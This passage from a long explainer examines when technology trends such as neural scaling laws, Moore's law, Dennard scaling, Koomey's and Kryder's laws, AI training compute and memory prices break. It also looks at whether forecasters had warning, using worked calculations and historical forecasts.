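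Models didn't stop improving there. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but more data, and did much better. If data grows as C^0.5, as Hoffmann's team recommended, Kaplan's law for data lets the loss fall as about C^(−0.048), which is almost as fast as the law for compute requires. Combining exponents from two different studies is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of the contradiction came from the 0.73 exponent. The contradiction was a sign that something was wrong with the formulas, but a forecaster could easily have mistaken it for a limit on language models.

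### Bends beyond the data

A scaling law can also change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted a formula from astrophysics that joins several power laws smoothly together. With a single break, it is

y = E + K × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−s × f)

Here y is the error or another score, and x is the input being increased, such as compute or data. E is the value y approaches as x grows, while K and c describe the first power law. The break is at x = d, where the exponent changes from c to c + s. A smaller f makes this change sharper. Each further break adds another bracket.

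With enough breaks, this formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Caballero's team therefore tested the formula on results from larger scales that they had left out of the fit. It predicted these results better than any of four simpler formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. In one case, it was accurate at scales more than 100,000 times larger than those used for fitting.

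The formula can describe a break, but that doesn't mean anyone can find its location in advance. Take a fairly sharp break with s = 0.5 and f = 0.2, and set E to zero for simplicity. The table shows how far y is below the original power law:

| Position | Difference from the original power law |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the way to the break | 0.0001% |
| Halfway to the break | 0.3% |
| Ten times beyond the break | 68% |

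No experiment could detect the first difference, and the second would be easy to mistake for noise. If the break were more gradual, with f = 1, y would already be about 5% lower a tenth of the way to the break, so experimenters would have a fair chance of noticing.

Caballero's team ran into this problem when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples, but they needed results from at least 720 to predict the rest of the curve accurately. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had done infinitely many runs, they still needed data from about 415 examples. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp enough break if it lies far enough beyond the largest experiment.

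Adding four-digit numbers is a narrow task, and the loss on ordinary text has been much smoother. But even if a trend doesn't break, small errors in the fit grow as it is extended further beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of the same scaling law, each from 128 runs. The estimates agreed near the data but gave very different values for E, the loss that remains however large the model gets. Of the two model designs they compared, one was better at every scale they tested. Their forecast of whether the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether they assumed both designs had the same E.

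A forecaster may never see this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for fitting scaling laws produce only a single best estimate.

The evidence above concerns models that learn from a fixed set of data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, so its score depends on the task and there may be no text to predict. Caballero and colleagues also fitted their formula to reinforcement learning, mainly for game-playing programs such as AlphaZero learning Connect Four. The predictions were accurate, but board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so the results may not extend to the varied tasks that developers now use to train language models.

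### From prediction error to ability

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake. They want to know whether the model can answer questions or write working code, and they can't infer that directly from a forecast of its loss.

The link between a language model's loss and its performance on specific tasks is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of language models on 46 tasks. Performance improved along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse as models improved, or went up and down.

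To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text, and the choice of that text also mattered. On a set of questions about conversations, which of two collections looked better depended on whether the shared text was ordinary web pages or computer code.

Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On one of them, a test of common sense, performance went up and down in the first study but improved steadily in the second, which gave the models a different number of answers to choose from. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study seemed to show no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The trend became visible with a wider range of models.

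This last case suggests that better experiments would raise the 39% figure. The three researchers say that the figure applies to current practice and that future methods may be more reliable. The figure also depends on how they define "predictable". A task where performance jumps might follow an S-curve, which isn't random but is very hard to extrapolate before the jump.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists scaling laws among the inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal", because they have been regular in the past. That is fair for forecasts of a model's loss, but much less so for forecasts of any particular ability.

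The best reply comes from later work by two of the same researchers. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues accept that many abilities are hard to predict from scale. But they rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, even when the models differ in size, design, and how they split text into tokens. Lourie's team checked this on several simple tasks and found that both of their model designs followed a common trend.

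If that is right, developers have a good reason to use scaling laws to choose between designs, because they don't need to predict any single ability. A design that needs less compute to reach every level of loss will also need less compute to reach every ability, including abilities that nobody predicted.

The finding helps a forecaster much less, because even if two models with the same loss have the same abilities, this doesn't tell us what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. Lourie's team also acknowledges that the finding stops applying when the training data changes, and developers rarely keep their data the same from one generation of models to the next.

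## What keeps the line straight, and why does the graph not show it?

Moore's law depends on inputs just as neural scaling laws do, although its graph has only years on the horizontal axis. The industry needed far more of these inputs in 2014 than in 1971 to get the same rate of progress.

### Rising research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. The four economists began with an identity:

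growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Productivity is defined as growth divided by effort, so growth always equals productivity times effort. Growth can therefore stay constant while productivity falls, as long as effort rises by the same factor.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of college-educated American men. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, although some of it went on machines and materials. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

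"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that chip density doubled every two years throughout, instead of measuring its growth. Doubling every two years is a continuous rate of about 35% a year (ln 2 / 2), or 41% compounded annually. With constant growth and 18 times the effort, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

By the same identity, growth would have been 35% / 18, or about 1.9% a year, with the productivity of 2014 and the effort of 1971. Density would have taken 36 years to double instead of two.

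The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they got a factor of 8, and a broader measure gave 26. With those factors, growth would be 4.4% and 1.3%. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since in 1971 Intel was three years old and had 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

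The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the extra effort adds less. Suppose progress depends on effort to the power 0.75, a value the economists use to check their results. Then 18 times the effort produces only about 9 times the progress, and growth at the 1971 level of effort would have been 4% a year, which still means doubling about every 17 years.

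Intel dominates the spending figures and could have distorted the result, so the blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only the equipment suppliers and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. Effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

Another objection is that none of this should be surprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* estimates that chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so one more doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first did. It seems reasonable that this would take a few dozen times as many researchers. Nintil similarly suggests that science may always have needed exponentially growing inputs to make steady progress.

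This is a fair objection to the idea that something has gone wrong with research, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to extend the line. If steady exponential growth normally needs growing inputs, the forecaster has to ask how long the inputs can keep growing. Some forecasters have linked the growth of AI time horizons to compute for this reason.

### What happens when effort stops growing?

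Bloom and colleagues also describe a model in which research gets harder as a technology improves:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of the technology (here, chip density), S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. The estimate for Moore's law is about 0.2, so each doubling of density divides research productivity by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The industry therefore needs about 15% more research effort after each doubling to keep the same pace.

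That is a very small increase compared with other fields. For corn yields, their estimates of β are 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research they count. After yields double, maintaining the same growth rate would take at least 23 times the effort. Chips could improve for so long partly because each doubling made the next one only slightly harder.

In this model, a freeze in research effort doesn't stop progress. If density is doubling every two years when effort stops growing, then t years later it has risen by a factor of (1 + 0.069t)^5:

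| Years after effort stops growing | Rise expected from the old trend | Rise in the model | Doubling time in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 1.9× | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 5.7× | 4.4× | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 32× | 14× | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,024× | 77× | 4.8 years |

After two years, density is only 4% below the old trend, a gap too small to notice on a logarithmic chart, but research budgets would have shown the change immediately.

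A cut in research effort slows growth sooner. In the model, halving the number of researchers immediately halves the growth rate, though in practice products already in development would probably hide the slowdown for a few years.

### One technology after another

Extra researchers can't help much once a technology is close to its limits, but the trend can still continue if a new technology takes over. Ray Kurzweil explains the long growth in computing power this way. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he responds to the suggestion that he chose data points to fit his curves. He says that adding more machines to his graphs reveals a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology.

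A made-up example shows how S-curves can add up to a nearly straight line. Suppose a total is the sum of four technologies, A to D, each following a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 0.5 (about 65% a year). Their ceilings are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and they reach half of those ceilings in years 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Total | Total if D is ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
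| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 5.5 | 184 | 178 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 676 | 610 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 1,793 | 1,040 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 6,103 | 1,170 |

On a logarithmic chart, the total stays within 10% of a straight line that rises tenfold every decade. B has almost stopped growing by year 30 and C by year 40, but the total barely shows it because the next technology is already growing quickly.

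The last column shows what happens if D arrives ten years late. In year 30 the total is 610, which is within 2% of the straight line and closer to it than the total with D on time. Ten years later, the total is less than a fifth of what it would have been with D on time. A forecaster who looked only at the total in year 30 would have missed that D was at 0.5 instead of 67, and so would have had no reason to worry.

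Many charts show the best machine available rather than a total, which makes their lines bumpier. In the example, the best technology goes from 50 to 92, 500, 924 and 5,000. Technologies can also multiply each other's effects, as in a Wharton School model that uses a product of S-curves.

Real chips show a similar pattern. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) found six waves of growth in the number of transistors per unit area on Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. A tenfold rise in six years means doubling every 1.8 years, or about every 2.7 years if a three-year pause is included.

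A curve with six waves is flexible enough to fit many histories, and a single company's products arrive in generations, so the exact number of waves may not mean much. But if three years with almost no growth are normal, a forecaster can't tell from such a pause whether the trend has ended or another wave is coming. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* reports that the two researchers expected density to level off after one or possibly two more waves.

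Broader trends may not show such regular steps. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a paper on long-run technological change, points out that innovations differ in size and in how fast they spread, so their overlaps should produce irregular fluctuations instead.

Kurzweil is probably right that computing has passed through a series of S-curves. His argument that the series will continue is weaker, because engineers have to invent each new technology, and having invented five doesn't guarantee a sixth. The series as a whole can also have a limit. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a large S-curve can be broken into a cascade of smaller ones. The straight line through several technologies could therefore be the early part of a larger S-curve.

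### Working to a shared schedule

Research effort rose by almost exactly the amount needed to keep Moore's law on track, probably because companies chose the rate of progress first and then spent whatever it took to achieve it. The Computer History Museum quotes Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, who in 2002 called Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". He added that Intel didn't accept the growing difficulty as an excuse for falling behind.

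If companies behave like this, their budgets grow as research gets harder, but the number of transistors stays on trend. A schedule also discourages chipmakers from moving early, because their suppliers haven't finished developing the machines and materials they would need. Chipmakers that move late lose sales to their rivals.

Around 1980, for example, memory chip manufacturers were preparing to move from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips. Most American companies tried to get a head start on the generation after that by using more advanced designs and production methods, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and soon controlled most of it.

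The expectation that everyone will keep to the schedule is partly self-fulfilling, so doubts about a few companies can make others fall behind too. Suppose a supplier has to spend $1 billion to develop a new machine and would earn $300 million from each chipmaker that buys it. With five buyers, it would make a profit of $500 million. If it expects two of them to postpone, it faces a loss of $100 million and cancels the machine. The other three chipmakers then can't keep to the schedule either, even though they still believe in it and have the money.

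Kelly's single maverick would have to pay for the machine alone or develop it in-house, which becomes less likely as the cost of each generation rises.

### The rising cost of factories

According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This is another effective law, and the rising cost limits how many companies can afford to keep up with Moore's law.

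An expensive factory can still be a good investment. A new factory costs about 41% more than one built two years earlier, but if it processes the same area of silicon, it makes twice as many transistors. The factory cost per transistor therefore falls by about 29%. The company only benefits if it can sell all those transistors, so the market has to keep growing.

Suppose the chip industry's sales double every eight years, while the cost of a factory quadruples. If the industry spends the same share of its sales on factories, the number it can afford halves every eight years. If 16 companies could each build a leading factory at the start, only 8 could after eight years, and only 1 after 32 years. If the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years, it would have doubled 16 times by then, and the graph would look equally straight with 16 companies or with one.

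The real figures are less tidy because companies can share factories or spend more of their revenue on them. For example, many chip designers pay for the same production lines at TSMC. But sharing also makes more of the industry depend on fewer companies.

### Do many contributors make a trend sturdier?

A more optimistic view is that a trend with many independent contributors should be more reliable than any one of them. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, describes each dot on a graph of exponential growth as a project with its own investors, competitors and chance of bankruptcy. The curves are remarkably smooth even though any of these projects could fail.

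Averaging does much to keep the line straight. Suppose 100 equally important firms each make progress at a rate that varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their good and bad years are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 20/√100, or 2 points.

The benefit of averaging is much smaller if the firms' results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two firms, the standard deviation of the average is about 10 points, and adding more firms would hardly reduce it. It is also about 10 points if the firms are independent but one of them accounts for half of the total.

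Averaging also removes only the fluctuations around a trend. If all 100 firms are approaching the same limit, their average slows down as much as each firm does. A smooth line can therefore make a forecaster more confident about next year, but it is not evidence that the trend will last another twenty years.

Having many contributors protects a trend mainly if they can replace each other. When most American companies were late with the 64-kilobit generation of chips, Japanese companies sold similar chips to the same customers, and the generation arrived more or less on schedule. Earlier, with less foreign competition, the same delays might have held up the whole industry.

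Suppliers in a chain can't replace each other like this. Suppose a new generation of chips needs ten machines and materials, each from a different company, and each has a 95% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty, it falls to 36%. Adding suppliers makes a delay more likely in this case because the whole generation has to wait for the slowest one.

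Competing companies can share a bottleneck. They may all buy from the same supplier, depend on the same investors or face the same physical limit. Averaging across them works well for years because their ordinary setbacks are independent, but it fails when the bottleneck affects all of them at once.

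## Which laws of computing have already broken, and was there warning?

Heat was a shared bottleneck of this kind. Around 2004 it ended the rapid rise in processor speeds across the industry, although engineers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. Three years earlier, Intel had published a paper explaining why the rise couldn't continue as before, but in the same paper it forecast speeds that processors still haven't reached.

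### Why smaller transistors used to stay cool

A processor's clock sends out regular pulses, and the chip takes one small step with each pulse. A speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) means a billion pulses a second. Whenever a transistor switches, it fills or empties a tiny store of electric charge, and this takes energy. The power it needs is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

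Under Dennard's scaling rule, engineers make every part of a transistor smaller by the same factor, say 1.4. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. If the engineers also lower the voltage by 1.4, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power changes by a factor of

(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 = 1/1.96

or about half. Its area also halves, so twice as many transistors fit into the same space. Each of them is 40% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

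Most of this saving comes from the voltage, because power depends on its square. The table shows what one such shrink does if the voltage falls less than it should:

| | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Heat per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls by a factor of 1.4 | 1.4× | 0.5× | 1× |
| Voltage falls by 15% | 1.4× | 0.7× | 1.4× |
| Voltage stays the same | 1.4× | 1× | 2× |
| Voltage and clock both stay the same | 1× | 0.7× | 1.4× |

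In the last row, the chip is no faster than the old one and still runs hotter if all its transistors are in use. For this reason, designers now often leave parts of a chip idle.

Manufacturers followed Dennard's rule loosely at first. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through most of the 1980s, when chips were cool enough to take the extra heat. They then lowered it to a little over 1 volt by the early 2000s, where it got stuck.

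A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through. The threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage, or the transistor becomes slow. But leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts. The 60-millivolt figure depends on the chip's temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't improve it. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 volts to 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by at least 100.

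For decades the leakage was so small that designers could ignore such increases, but by about 2005 it accounted for a large part of a chip's power. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, which was only a few atoms thick. Differences between individual transistors made things worse, because the slowest transistors limited a chip's speed and the smallest determined how much it leaked. Naffziger (2006) shows chips whose top speeds varied by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage varied by a factor of more than three.

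Dennard's team foresaw part of this in their 1974 paper, which points out that the current leaking through a transistor below its threshold voltage doesn't shrink with everything else. Engineers therefore had a warning from the beginning, but they couldn't tell from it whether the problem would matter in ten years or in fifty.

### Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 gigahertz

Clock speeds nearly doubled every two years in the 1990s, and by the end of 2000 Intel was selling a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) presented Intel's forecast that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The forecast was slightly cautious, since doubling every two years would have given about 34 GHz.

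The transistor forecast was about right. Intel's Core i7-980X of 2010 had 1.17 billion. But Intel's fastest desktop processor that year was rated at 3.6 GHz, so the clock speed forecast was roughly six to eight times too high.

Intel had made the opposite mistake in 1989. Its engineers extrapolated twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz (0.25 GHz). The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors but ran about six times as fast as the 250 megahertz in the forecast. Both forecasts missed the transistor count by less than 20% but missed the clock speed by a factor of six or more, too low in 1989 and too high in the later forecast.

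Clock speed was harder to predict because its growth had more than one source. Gelsinger attributed a factor of 13 in the 1990s to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to design. Much of the gain from design came from cutting the chip's work into shorter steps, so the chip did less in each clock cycle. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, explains why this was coming to an end. Each step needs some time to pass on its result, and below a certain length the clock can't produce clean pulses. Kahng, who chaired a working group for the industry's roadmap, concluded that clock speed would no longer double with each generation of chips. That would have been true even without the problem of heat.

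Gelsinger knew about the heat too. He calculated that if the trends of the previous thirty years continued, processors would soon use far more power than anyone could supply or remove as heat, and he wrote that "business as usual" would not work. He recommended putting several processors on one chip, along with larger on-chip memories and special-purpose circuits, all of which the industry later did. Yet he still ended the paper by forecasting 20 to 30 GHz. He may have reasoned that engineers had beaten the bold forecast of 1989 and would do so again, since he refers to it in the same sentence.

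*Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reported that Intel expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz during its lifetime. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* described 8 to 10 GHz as realistic within five years, at about 0.85 volts. The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 GHz.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which chipmakers and their suppliers set out a common schedule, went furthest. The table compares the 2001 edition, as Kahng presented it, with the rated speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor:

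| Year | Roadmap of 2001 | Sold by Intel | Roadmap divided by actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz | 3.2 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.0 GHz | 7.2 |

Some processors were faster. In 2010 IBM sold a mainframe chip that ran at 5.2 GHz, and desktop chips of the 2020s can reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, but these speeds are still far below those in the roadmap.

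The same roadmap contained figures that should have raised doubts. It assumed that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.003 volts. Leakage would rise a thousandfold over the same period. Kahng's slides describe power lost to leakage as a serious problem, especially from 2007 onwards. Anyone who compared the roadmap's clock and leakage tables could have seen that the projected clock speeds depended on solving the leakage problem.

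### Was the roadmap a forecast?

The roadmap's numbers were partly targets. ITRS (2001) describes earlier editions as both an outlook on the industry's major trends and a set of "clear targets" for researchers. Kahng lists "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions in the process. The committees used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. So an engineer might read the figure of 11.5 GHz in 2010 as a set of problems to solve rather than as a forecast.

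A planner outside the industry would probably have read the roadmap as a prediction, and recent experience supported that. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reported that the 1999 edition had set a clock speed of 2.1 GHz for 2001, and that chipmakers were reaching it. The figure for 2002 was 2.5 GHz, which proved too low, as Intel was selling a 3.06 GHz processor before the end of that year. Soon afterwards, the forecasts became much too high.

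Intel recognised the break quickly because it couldn't cool its own products. According to TechSpot, in early 2003 the company unveiled Tejas, a successor to the Pentium 4 meant to start at 7 GHz or more. Intel delayed the chip, then cancelled it in May 2004. That September, Intel's *Keynote Transcript* described chips with two or more processors as an "inflection point" for the industry.

The roadmap's forecasts for clock speed took longer to change. In July 2005, *Chip Industry Entering New Era* quoted Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who helped to lead the project, as saying that the new proposal was "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling. The 2005 edition still had clock speeds growing by about 17% a year until 2022, which would have made them fifteen times as high. The committees did not cut this rate to 8% until 2007, when they added the limit on power to their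 reasons. By 2011 they had cut it to about 4%.

This was three years after Intel cancelled Tejas, and the people writing the roadmap worked in the industry. They may have been reluctant to give up a target before they had to. When asked about the episode years later, Dennard said that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

### Computations per joule

The energy efficiency of computers depended on the same falling voltage. In 2010, Koomey's team published its law that this efficiency doubles about every 1.57 years. Koomey used it to forecast that the battery needed for a fixed amount of computing would shrink by half every year and a half, or about a hundredfold every ten years.

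In 2016 Koomey and Naffziger reexamined the data and found that efficiency had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that rate, efficiency grows about 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the old rate. So the trend had slowed about ten years before it became known as a law.

The slowdown was easy to miss on the original chart, which covered more than sixty years and about forty doublings, or a factor of a trillion. By 2009, efficiency had fallen to about a fifth of what the old trend predicted. On a logarithmic axis with twelve gridlines, that shortfall is smaller than the gap between two adjacent lines. The straight line still explained over 98% of the variation.

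Efficiency began to slow around 2000, but clock speeds kept rising until about 2004, partly because chipmakers let processors use more electricity. The Pentium 4 went from about 55 watts at its launch to 115 watts four years later. The extra power kept the clock trend looking healthy for a few more years, but power use couldn't keep rising once desktop computers had reached the limit of affordable cooling.

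Physics limits how efficient computers can be, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Even if efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, the best computers of 2022 would need several more decades to reach this limit. A forecaster who looked only at Landauer's limit in 2000 would have seen no reason to expect a slowdown.

Not every measure has slowed. The chipmaker AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient in typical use between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. In typical use a processor spends most of its time waiting, so engineers can save a lot of energy by switching off whatever is idle. Koomey's figure of 2.6 years is for computers working at full capacity, which is much closer to how AI data centres run.

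### Hard disks

The first disk drive, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005 drives stored more than 100 billion, an average growth of about 44% a year. The pace was never steady, and it jumped from 25% to over 100% a year at the end of the century, but density rose so reliably that people called the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate.

In 2009 Kryder and Chang Soo Kim forecast in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?* that a small drive with two disks would hold over 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020, assuming growth of about 40% a year. In 2020 such drives held about 2 terabytes, and disk storage cost around $20 per terabyte instead of $1, so both figures were wrong by a factor of about 20.

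Kryder and Kim mainly wanted to know, however, whether a newer type of memory could replace disks, and they concluded that it would struggle to compete on price. That was still true for bulk storage in 2020, although flash memory had taken over in laptops. A comparison between two technologies can still be right despite a large forecasting error if both improve less than predicted.

Progress in disk storage slowed because engineers faced three linked problems that they couldn't solve separately. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains. Smaller bits need smaller grains, but if a grain is too small, its own heat can flip it and erase the data. Grains made of a more stable material keep their data, but the drive's writing head is too weak to change them. Seagate solved this by heating each spot with a laser while writing. The company started working on this around 2000 but didn't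 sell such drives in large numbers until the 2020s.

Physicists had warned about unstable grains long before. In 1997 Stanley Charap and two colleagues calculated that the usual recording method would fail at about 36 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers passed that density within about five years by improving the materials and the layout of the bits. By 2020 they had reached roughly 1,000 gigabits per square inch with a different recording method. Charap's team was right about what would eventually stop the trend, but an investor who relied on their figure in 1997 would have missed most of the growth.

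The break was harder to recognise because of a flood in Thailand in late 2011, which hit several factories that supplied much of the world's disk industry. Disk prices rose steeply, and buyers had good reason to expect them to recover and then keep falling as before. Prices recovered over the next two years or so, but didn't return to their old rate of decline. Density growth had already slowed, and the shortage had hidden the slowdown.

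### The largest AI training runs

The trends covered so far all lasted for decades. "AI and Compute", which OpenAI published in May 2018, described one that was only about five years old. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold in total. The last and largest run in the data trained AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, from October 2017.

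Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that most of this growth came from companies increasing their budgets. The compute available per dollar was growing between 4 and 12 times more slowly. He concluded that even Google or Amazon could keep increasing spending this quickly for only a few years.

By a rough calculation, the trend could not have lasted much longer. A training run with 100 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $700 million in late 2019, which a large company could have paid. But if the trend had continued, the cost would have risen almost tenfold every year, reaching hundreds of billions of dollars for a single run by late 2022.

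Carey was right. The table extends OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero, at about 10²³ operations, to the release dates of two later models. The figure for GPT-3 comes from its size and training data, and the figure for GPT-4 uses Asterisk's estimate that it took 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Operations expected from the trend | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
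| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ |

By 2020 the trend was already too high by a factor of almost 200, and by 2023 by a factor of more than 1,000.

It's less clear that OpenAI's trend broke. Its data ended with AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time, and ending on such a high point makes a trend line too steep. In early 2022 Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues used a larger collection of models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Asterisk cites a similar result from the research organisation Epoch AI, an increase of about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, or one doubling every five months. The pace has since stayed at around four- or fivefold a year. OpenAI's trend may therefore have been a fast stretch of a slower one, but five years of data were too few to tell.

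Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, drew a different lesson from OpenAI's figures. If recent AI progress had taken 300,000 times as much compute, then each unit of compute had achieved less than people thought, and progress would slow if compute couldn't keep growing that fast. One reply at the time was that people might have underestimated how good the systems already were, in which case they had no reason to lower their estimates of what each unit of compute achieved.

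Garfinkel's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Compute did grow more slowly, but GPT-3 needed only about three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and could do a far wider range of things, because developers had found a better use for compute than training systems to play Go. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the slowdown in compute and still been wrong about the results.

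### Is the memory shortage a break?

Computers keep the data they are working on in memory called DRAM. A price series from the research group AI Impacts shows that the price of a gigabyte of memory fell on average about tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020. Since about 2010, though, it has fallen at a rate that would take about 14 years to produce a tenfold drop.

The cause was again physical. Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, which is hard to shrink without losing the charge. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* describes a sudden shift to much slower shrinking, with fairly steady progress since. It also mentions a plan to build DRAM cells in many layers, which could speed up the trend again.

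In 2025 memory prices stopped falling and rose sharply. The market research firm TrendForce recorded a rise in the contract price of one common chip, an 8-gigabit DDR4, from $1.35 in March to $9.30 in December, and memory prices rose further in early 2026. At the rate prices had fallen since 2010, that increase undoes about twelve years of decline. DDR4 is an extreme example because manufacturers were phasing it out, but newer types also became much more expensive. AI data centres were buying huge amounts of memory, and manufacturers had moved production to the stacked type that AI chips use. They had a financial incentive to do so. Asterisk had put the price of the most advanced stacked memory at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary DRAM.

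On the evidence so far, the recent memory shortage is part of a cycle. Memory prices have jumped before, because demand can rise within months while a new factory takes years to build. Prices more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then lost the whole gain by the end of 2019. High prices fund new factories, which later produce more than the market needs. Nothing in the recent shortage suggests that memory has become harder to make.

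The Thai flood is a reason for some caution, because a shortage can end while a slower underlying trend continues. The slowdown of around 2010 does count as a break. If prices are still well above their 2024 level a few years after the new factories open, perhaps because demand from AI keeps growing as fast as supply, 2025 will look like another break.

### Has Moore's law ended?

People have announced the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has existed, including IBM's scientists in 1978 and 1988. The documents containing the clock forecasts of 2001 also included concerns about transistors. Gelsinger considered the trend safe for at least a decade, or until chips reached a feature size of about 30 nanometres. Intel reached 32 nanometres in 2010 and continued to smaller sizes after that.

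Kahng expected ordinary transistors to run into serious difficulties from around 2007. He listed possible remedies, including a better insulator under the gate and transistors that stand up from the surface like a fin. Intel introduced the insulator in 2007 and fin-shaped transistors in 2012. The roadmap was a good guide to what engineers would have to invent, although its clock-speed forecasts were badly wrong.

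If transistor counts had doubled every two years, as Moore's law predicts, from the 2,250 in Intel's first processor in 1971, a chip in 2022 would have about 107 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from that year, has 80 billion, which is close for a projection spanning more than fifty years. The H100 is also much larger than Intel's chip, so transistor density has grown more slowly than transistor count.

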